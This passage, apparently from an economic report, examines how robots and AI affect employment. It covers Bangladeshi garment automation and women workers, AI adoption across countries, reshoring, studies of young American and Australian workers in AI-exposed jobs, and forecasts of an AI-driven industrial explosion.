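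Aitu estimates that its newer robot would pay for itself in about 18 months in China. If the whole benefit is saved wages, that would take more than 11 years at the Bangladeshi wage, which is probably longer than the robot would last. Lou said that far more Chinese garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace, so factories in China may at first hire fewer replacements.

Automatic knitting machines can cost less than the labor they replace, even in Bangladesh. Mohammadi Fashion Sweaters in Dhaka began phasing out manual knitting in 2012 and had finished by 2017. According to Business Standard (2018), it had 173 German-made machines, which had replaced about 500 workers, or nearly three per machine. Three workers at $118 a month cost $4,248 a year, so a machine that lasted ten years would pay for itself at a price of up to $42,000. Bangla Tribune's *RMG automation won't reduce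 scope for manual labour* gives a price of 1.5 million taka for one type of automatic knitting machine, which is $12,000 to $18,000 depending on the year's exchange rate.

Automatic cutting machines can also pay for themselves quickly. A clothing manufacturer in Vietnam told the ILO that one it bought in 2015 replaced 15 workers and would recover its cost in about 18 months.

### Which jobs have gone in Bangladesh

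Cutting lost the largest share of its workers, at 48%, compared with 27% in sewing, according to Just Style's report on the BRAC University study. Sweater factories had the largest reduction of any factory type, at 37% per production line. The researchers surveyed 429 workers in and around Dhaka and interviewed others in the industry. Their figures show where machines save labour but are not a count of jobs lost across Bangladesh.

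Apparel Resources reports that two or three operators can cut 8,000 to 10,000 pieces a day with automatic equipment. Its article *Automation lifts Bangladesh's garment output, accelerates job losses* quotes a denim manufacturer who said that a line that once needed 90 workers could run with nearly half as many. Bangladeshi manufacturing as a whole lost 1.4 million jobs between 2013 and 2023, though the article attributes all of these losses to the clothing industry.

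In the clothing industry itself, employment has stayed at around 4 million while exports have more than tripled, from $12.5 billion in 2010 to $40 billion in 2024, according to figures from the research organisation RAPID reported in The Daily Star's *Garment exports triple in 15 years, but jobs remain stagnant*. RAPID also calculated that the industry needed 220 workers for every $1 million of exports in 2010 and 90 in 2024. Those ratios don't quite fit the claim of level employment, since they imply a rise from 2.75 million to 3.6 million workers. On both sets of figures, labour per dollar of exports fell by more than half.

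At the 2010 ratio, exports of $40 billion would have required 8.8 million workers, about 5 million more than the factories employed. That difference can't all be attributed to machines, because clothing prices rose, some factories moved to more expensive garments, and better management can also raise output per worker. But the pattern is what one would expect if factories were often avoiding hiring.

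A study by the Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies (BIDS) suggests that direct job losses have been smaller. It found that two to four workers lost their jobs for each $1 million that factories spent on new equipment, according to The Daily Star's *Female workforce in garment industry slips to 53%*. That sum would buy about 55 knitting machines at $18,000 each, enough to replace some 160 people at Mohammadi's rate. Either most of the equipment saved far less labour, or growing factories found other work for the people it replaced. The union leader Jolly Talukdar told Bangla Tribune that, because factories were expanding, few knitters became unemployed when the machines arrived.

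That protection is now weaker. Bangladesh's clothing exports fell by 1.6% in the year to June 2026, and Biswas reports that nearly 400 of the country's more than 7,000 factories closed within three years. More than 19,000 workers lost their jobs in the first half of 2026. Employers blamed weak orders, expensive gas, power cuts and bank interest rates of 12 to 15%, not machines. No official count separates these job losses from those caused by automation, according to *Automation brings both prospects and risks to Bangladesh's apparel industry*.

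### Women's share of the workforce

Women made up about 80% of Bangladesh's garment workers until 1994 and 76% in 1995, according to the German development agency GIZ (2025). The Financial Express' *Women's participation shrinking across key sectors amid structural barriers* lists later estimates from several organisations, which suggest a long decline in this share.

| 1980–94 | 1995 | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 | 2021 | 2023 |
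|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 70% | 63% | 56% | 54% | 53% |

The estimates come from different surveys, and those for 2016 to 2018 range from 53 to 61%. The two BIDS figures, for 2014 and 2023, are the most comparable and differ by only three percentage points. Most of the decline therefore came before 2014, and Mohammadi began replacing its manual knitters only in 2012. Factories had started modernising in the early 2000s, so machines may have contributed before 2012, but they are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

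Automation seems to put women at a disadvantage. Almost a third of female garment workers never finished primary school, compared with 18% of men, according to IANS's *Women losing jobs in Bangladesh's ready-made garment industry* (2026). Men have usually learned to operate more kinds of machine. Employers who buy expensive equipment also want to run it at night, but they are reluctant to put women on night shifts because of concerns about their safety. FashionUnited's *Study* reports that 41% of workers in the BRAC University study had received no formal training, and that women took part in training less than men.

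Women also leave because of harassment, long hours and the difficulty of raising children near the factories. BIDS found that the children of garment workers were less interested in the work.

In Vietnam, women still hold 75 to 80% of garment jobs, according to The Daily Star's *RMG's automation and green growth have a gender problem*. Chang and colleagues found a similar share, 77%, across textiles, clothing and footwear. New machinery therefore doesn't inevitably push women out. Training, night transport and managers' attitudes probably affect who gets to run it.

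The Centre for Policy Dialogue, a research institute in Dhaka, made a much gloomier forecast in July 2026. It estimated that 1.22 million Bangladeshi garment jobs were at risk and that about 60% of the women in the industry could lose their jobs by 2041, according to Daily Observer's *AI puts 1.22 million Bangladesh garment jobs at risk* (2026). The ILO's experience is a reason to be cautious about when such losses will happen.

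### Machines arrive sooner but do less of the work

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies, from steamships to the internet, spread through more than 130 countries over two centuries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), they found that poor countries now get new technologies much sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively they use them has grown. Decades after getting its first tractors or computers, a poor country may still use far fewer of them for the size of its economy than a rich one does.

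Records seldom show exactly when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Mestieri estimated the date from the amount in use each year. They assumed that use follows a curve of the same basic shape in every country, growing quickly at first and then slowing to a steady long-run rate. A longer adoption lag moves a country's curve to the right, while lower intensity of use moves it down.

The growth rate helps to distinguish late adoption from low intensity of use. Suppose a leading country has 80 telephones per 100 people and adds 2% a year, while two poorer countries each have 20 per 100. If one of them is adding 25% a year, it is still on the steep part of the adoption curve and probably started late. If the other is adding only 2%, it has passed that stage and settled at a lower level of use.

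In the model, these two changes account for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and cause and effect are hard to separate, since poverty also leads countries to buy fewer machines. The finding that lags and intensity moved in opposite directions depends less on the growth model.

Clothing exporters in Bangladesh can buy the same German knitting machines as European firms, so a new model may reach Dhaka quickly. But three workers there together cost $4,248 a year, so only the cheapest or most productive machines are worth buying, and people continue to do the rest of the work.

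### AI use by country

AI has also reached most countries quickly, but people in rich countries use it far more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in February that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) measured how heavily each country uses one product, the chatbot Claude. They divided each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population.

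| Israel | Singapore | South Korea | Indonesia | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.2 |

India had 7.2% of Claude conversations, the second-largest share of any country, but use per working-age person was about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. Over half of Indian use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that software workers account for much of India's use.

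These scores come from August 2025 and cover only one company's chatbot, which it doesn't offer in China. They leave out use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Chinese models. Like Anthropic's figures for American occupations, they also leave out AI inside machines, so they are a fair guide to the gap in office work but a poor one to the gap between factories.

### When rich countries buy the robots

A poor country can lose jobs to automation abroad even if its own factories don't automate. If robots make production cheap enough in a rich country, companies may stop buying from low-wage suppliers and make the goods at home, which economists call reshoring. The World Bank's *Shifting Gears to Propel Bangladesh's Growth Engine* warns that industrial robots in rich countries are making wages less important to competitiveness.

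Marius Faber looked for this effect in Mexico, which sells most of its exports to the United States. In *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), he compared Mexican areas between 1990 and 2015 by how much their export industries competed with American industries that were adding robots. Employment did worse in the more exposed areas, and less educated machine operators in factories suffered most. Exports fell in a similar pattern, which suggests that lost orders were the cause.

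Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler (2019) studied the same two countries from 2004 to 2014 in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* They also found that American robots reduced the growth of Mexican exports, but they found no overall effect on factory employment, because gains elsewhere offset losses in areas with many easily automated jobs. Both studies found the same effect on exports and the same groups to be vulnerable. Their results differ on whether gains elsewhere made up for the losses, and the different periods may explain part of that difference.

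Evidence from more countries is more encouraging. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (2018), by Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers, found that when industries in rich countries used more robots, they imported more from poorer countries in the same broad industry, and their exports to those countries rose even more. Robots make the final product cheaper, so a manufacturer sells more of it and needs more parts.

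Suppose an American car maker buys robots and brings 10% of its parts production home. If lower prices raise its sales by 25%, it will import 12.5% more parts than before (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125). If sales rise by only 5%, imports will fall by 5.5%. Robots can therefore increase trade in one industry and reduce it in another, and factories in a Mexican town can lose their orders while Mexico's total trade grows.

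This research is only a loose guide to clothing, because most of the robots it covers were in industries such as cars and electronics. Bangladesh's clothing exports show no sign of production moving back to America. In the year to June 2026, its sales to the United States rose slightly, while those to the European Union fell. This is weak evidence, because tariffs and consumer demand also affect exports.

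Robots in China may threaten Bangladesh's clothing industry more than robots in the United States or Germany. As Chinese wages rose, buyers moved some orders to cheaper countries, including Bangladesh and Vietnam. If robots keep Chinese factories competitive, fewer orders will move. The ILO researchers considered this prospect more worrying than robots in Southeast Asia's own factories. Hoque, Rasiah and colleagues (2021), in *Linkages among automation, job displacement and reshoring*, expected people to keep sewing fashionable and complicated clothes while machines replaced many of those who make basic garments. Basic garments such as T-shirts and plain trousers are a large part of what Bangladesh sells.

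Robots in a developing country's own factories can also create jobs. The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025) estimated that between 2018 and 2022 robots helped create work for about 2 million skilled formal workers in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, and displaced about 1.4 million less skilled ones. The net gain of 600,000 is much better than the ILO's forecast might have suggested, but it does little to help sewing workers who can't become technicians. The estimate did not cover Cambodia, where clothing, textiles and footwear provided almost 60% of factory jobs in 2012.

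## Whether office workers or physical workers lose jobs first

People often infer from rankings of digitisation that physical workers will be the last to lose jobs to AI. They reason that AI needs digital data and software, and that mines, builders and hauliers have little of either, so these industries will adopt AI late and lose jobs late.

Since language models became popular, the clearest signs of lost opportunities have been among young people in office jobs, which fits the conclusion that office workers lose jobs first. The reasoning behind that conclusion is much weaker, because mines in the Pilbara were using self-driving trucks 14 years before ChatGPT appeared and didn't need chatbots to do it.

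### From missing data to missing jobs

Firms that use AI don't always have to supply the data it needs. A builder needs digital records of past projects if it wants a program to predict which projects will run over budget, but a haulier that keeps its invoices on paper can still use a driverless truck, because the seller has already trained the software.

A lack of data matters most when a firm's work is unlike anyone else's. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a manufacturer that wanted software to recognise its spare parts in customers' photographs. No outside supplier was likely to have enough pictures of those parts. But all hauliers need trucks that recognise the same cars and lane markings, so one company can gather the data for all of them.

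Low digitisation delays some kinds of automation more than others. A quarry can buy driverless trucks much as farmers once bought tractors, and whether the trucks pay for themselves depends more on the quarry's wages and shifts than on its digital records. Construction is slow to adopt automation partly because so many of its firms are small, which better record-keeping wouldn't change.

The last step, from late adoption to late job losses, is the weakest. Adoption doesn't necessarily reduce employment, since a firm may grow or give its staff other work. Workers can also lose their jobs because a competitor automates, so a workshop with no computers could be among the first to close. French manufacturers that bought robots took business from rivals that didn't, and Mexican exporters lost orders to American factories with robots.

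### A bakery's case for computer vision

Svanberg and colleagues based their forecast largely on costs. They identified 414 tasks that people in American non-farm businesses do at least partly by eye, and asked whether software as accurate as a competent worker would cost less than that worker's time.

Their example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Software that did all the checking would save $14,400 a year. The researchers took their main engineering costs from an earlier AI project, and also tried a "bare-bones" version that needed only a small team, with free data and computing. If each system lasts five years, and the firm pays nothing for data, computing or interest, the sums come out like this:

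| | Building the system | Yearly maintenance | Average yearly cost | Bakers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full project | $1,765,000 | $242,840 | $595,840 | 207 |
| Bare-bones project | $165,000 | $122,840 | $155,840 | 55 |

Svanberg and colleagues found that, across the economy, firms would profit from automating 23% of these visual tasks, measured by pay. The tasks made up only 1.6% of all pay, so the profitable part was about 0.4% of all pay. While 36% of jobs included at least one task that computer vision might do, only 8% included one that would be profitable to automate. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

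The 23% reflects prices in 2022 and 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The model is more useful for showing how much automation depends on how fast costs fall. The bakery with five bakers could afford the full project after about five and a half years if the project became 50% cheaper every year, but only after 35 years if it became 10% cheaper. In the researchers' simulation, a 50% annual fall made half of the visual work worth automating by 2026, while a 10% fall left the share below half in 2042. They expected computing to become about 22% cheaper each year, but data and engineers' time to fall in price less predictably.

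The bakery could also buy the software from a supplier. If one system could serve the whole economy, 88% of the visual work would have been worth automating even at the old prices. In the newer model by Li and colleagues, the share rises from about 11% for firms acting alone to 96.7% if each group of similar businesses shares a system. According to the 2024 study, suppliers were unlikely to reach that scale soon, because selling to thousands of small firms is slow and a system trained in one workplace may fail in another. General-purpose models that need little extra training would remove part of that obstacle.

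Neil Thompson, one of this model's creators, expected more automation in retail and healthcare than in construction or mining, according to MIT News. This is only limited evidence that physical industries come last, because the model excludes driving, the main job that mines have automated. The researchers left driving out because it needs much more than software that interprets images.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

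The most detailed evidence on office jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with. Software development and customer service are among the highly exposed ones.

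Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. This gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6%.

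Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use the Claude chatbot mainly to have tasks done for them. Employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to learn or to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from experience, which would explain why beginners are affected most.

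Payroll records of this kind can show which groups diverged, when, and whether hiring or departures changed, but they can't show that AI was the cause because they don't record which firms used it. Other possible causes are higher interest rates, a poor market for graduates in general, and working from home, which is more common in exposed jobs and may make employers prefer people who already know the job. The researchers tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in each respect. The table uses a slightly different measure from the 19%, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

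| What the comparison allows for | Gap at ages 22 to 25, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that aren't, and working from home explains little of it. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after adjusting for all three, what remains is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is best at the kind of work graduates do. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although the gap was roughly back to its earlier level by November 2022.

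Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern against public statistics. They measured how far young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen behind their employment elsewhere, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. This removes any change that affected both age groups equally. They repeated the calculation for two earlier periods, when language models could not have been responsible:

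| 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| −15% | −18% | −16% |

Young people in these industries evidently do badly in downturns for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The recent episode isn't identical, because older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier two but apparently not in the latest. A separate household survey showed a gap of about 12%, but when Meng and Chen analysed the data another way, the gap shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

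Other research is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment, and a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff. Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew in more exposed American sectors, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). These results don't necessarily conflict, because an industry can employ more people overall while hiring fewer junior staff.

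### Slower growth in Australia

*AI and employment in Australia*, published by Australia's employment department (DEWR) in July 2026, found a weaker pattern. It ranked occupations by how much of their work generative AI might automate. From November 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth.

Filing clerks, keyboard operators and telemarketers are among the most exposed to AI, but routine office jobs like these had been declining for years. The department therefore compared growth in 355 occupations with each one's trend before ChatGPT. Occupations with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2% fewer workers in February 2026 than their earlier trends implied. The estimate was no longer statistically significant when the department used either of two other measures of exposure or left out the pandemic years.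 It is stronger evidence that growth slowed in exposed occupations than that AI caused the slowdown.

Young Australians also fared differently from young Americans. Employment grew slightly faster among Australians aged 20 to 24 than among older workers, and unemployment among young graduates stayed low. If language models alone were responsible for the American gap, one might expect a similar gap in Australia, although a stronger economy or slower adoption there could have hidden the effect.

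All these studies are limited as evidence of who loses jobs first because they compare office jobs with less exposed ones, many of them physical. If language models cut office employment by 5% while robots cut warehouse employment by 5%, the comparison would show no gap. The studies are reasonable evidence that language models affect offices before building sites. They provide little evidence on whether robots and driverless vehicles are taking physical jobs at the same time, and the Australian department left such technology out of its analysis.

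### Nearly two centuries of patents

Over a longer period, technology clearly affected physical workers first. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured which jobs technology has affected since the mid-19th century. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), the researchers collected patents from 1850 to 2024 and had a language model describe the tasks of the occupations in each US census. They counted a task as exposed if a patent's text closely matched it. For instance, a patent for a steam shovel would match the task of digging with a spade.

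Manual tasks were by far the most exposed from the start. Mental tasks became steadily more exposed from the middle of the 20th century, as computers spread, but manual tasks remained the most exposed. Few patents have ever matched tasks that involve dealing with people, and such patents made up about 5% by 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*.

Since 1910, occupations with more tasks exposed to technology have generally grown more slowly. But occupations tended to grow if technology affected only a few of their tasks, because workers could spend more time on the rest. For example, software that adds up columns lets an accountant advise more clients, but it replaces all the work of a clerk employed only to add them up.

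Liu and colleagues then used this history to simulate the next five to ten years. Their model predicts AI will reverse the old pattern and favour occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often male. Demand would fall most for jobs that need an average level of education, and clerical, technical and managerial work would all lose ground.

This is a forecast of relative demand, so physical workers could gain in relative terms and still lose jobs. Suppose a town has 60 office jobs and 40 physical ones. If it loses ten office jobs and two physical ones, the physical share of jobs rises from 40% to 43%.

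The historical part can establish that exposure and slower growth went together across many technologies, which a study of the past four years can't do, but it can't show that a particular invention caused a particular decline. The forecast also depends on AI remaining mostly a tool for mental work. If the same models learn to control robot arms cheaply, many more manual tasks will be exposed to AI than the simulation assumed.

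### From Toledo to San Jose

Language models also threaten jobs in different places from earlier automation. Robots eliminated the most jobs around Detroit and in other areas that made cars. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published separate estimates for automation in general and for AI that finds patterns in data, which it compares in *Automation and AI sound similar, but may have vastly different impacts*.

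| | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for automation | Toledo, Greensboro, Lakeland, Las Vegas | |
| Exposure to AI | San Jose, Seattle, Salt Lake City | El Paso, Las Vegas, Daytona Beach |

Las Vegas appears near the top of one list and near the bottom of the other. Its hotels and restaurants employ many people in routine physical and service jobs, and relatively few who analyse data.

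Those estimates came before ChatGPT, but later work on language models finds a similar geographic pattern. Mark Muro of Brookings said in Route Fifty's *'Not your parents' automation'* (2025) that the new exposure is "much more urban" than with earlier forms of automation. Jobs in manufacturing, construction and food preparation are less exposed and tend to be outside the big cities. Muro, Jones and Methkupally found in *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026) that 62 of the 100 most exposed American counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. They attribute this to the kinds of jobs people do there.

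High exposure to AI could help a city as well as hurt it. If lawyers in Seattle use AI to win more clients, the city gains income that a less exposed town does not. A large city also has many employers, so someone who loses an office job there may find another more easily than a driver in a remote mining town. But cafés, cleaners and builders that rely on office workers would lose customers if many offices stopped hiring. An industry could also lose jobs in one region and then in another. In mining, AI that replaced some control room staff would eliminate jobs in Perth, after driverless trucks had already removed drivers' jobs in the Pilbara.

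### How the gap could close

Even if AI affects offices first, physical workers may have less time to prepare than the slow spread of earlier machines suggests. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe an "industrial explosion" that begins with AI directing workers. For example, someone with little training might install electrical equipment by following instructions through a headset. AI would then run automated factories, including those that make robots, so production could grow without more people.

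The first stage could benefit physical workers, because each would produce more and companies would want to build a great deal. It could also bring them competition from unemployed office workers. If a headset lets an office worker do part of an electrician's job, electricians' pay could fall before any robot can wire a building.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the second stage could go. Binder assumes AI that can do any human mental work at a competitive price, and argues that such a system could also control robots. He accepts that current systems are not close to this. He also assumes no new production technology, and that the machines' owners reinvest most of what the machines produce.

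His calculation uses official tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity needed to make machine tools. At present there is little point in building far more factories, because nobody would be available to work in them. With robot workers, an economy could put its output into more machines and robots, which would then produce still more.

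A simplified economy shows how much reinvestment affects growth. Suppose that each year 100 machines can make 100 new ones, or consumer goods that take the same effort, and 12 machines wear out. If people consume 80% of the output, 20 new machines are left. Twelve replace the worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 8%. If people consumed nothing, it would grow by 88%.

Binder found that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output about once a year. Doubling would still take well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months.

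Those rates are for an economy that is already automated. With today's factories as the starting point, he expects total production to take several years to double, because there are few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from 2025, also predicts a relatively gradual start, because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots.

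The cost of robots is another reason to expect a slow start. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could repay its price in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. Running day and night at half a person's speed and with 90% uptime, Agility's Digit would take about two years and eight months to repay its current cost. A $30,000 price is plausible for robots made in the same numbers as cars, but customers would have to buy robots at higher prices before production reached that scale.

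Energy supply would also slow the automation of physical work. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) consider what would happen if growth in electricity use rose from 3% to 15% a year, so that use doubled about every five years instead of every 23. They conclude that growth at the higher rate would exhaust the Earth's energy resources within decades. Expansion therefore couldn't continue forever, but electricity use could double several times first, and a few doublings would be enough to transform employment.

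Materials seem a smaller obstacle, at least in total. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so Binder argues that even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run short, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. But national totals can hide shortages of particular goods, and a robot factory that lacks one kind of motor can't use extra steel instead.

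Some physical work may also remain unautomated for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if production depends on physical tasks that are too costly to automate, demand for human labour persists however good AI becomes at everything else. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran out. This assumes that people can make that move, but a retired driver or a former accountant may not be able to.

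Of the objections, he takes regulation most seriously as a cause of delay, but he doubts it could stop the process, because a state that banned the robots would lose business to one that allowed them. Dockworkers' contracts and California's truck rules show that unions and governments can delay a technology for years in one place while other places adopt it.

Binder regards a few years' delay as trivial compared with the uncertainty about when such capable AI will arrive, but the delay determines whether office or physical workers lose their jobs first. He thinks factories might well employ more people during the early boom, as companies compete for anyone who can build and operate machines. Physical workers' pay and prospects could then improve while office jobs disappear, but the machines they built could replace them only a few years later.
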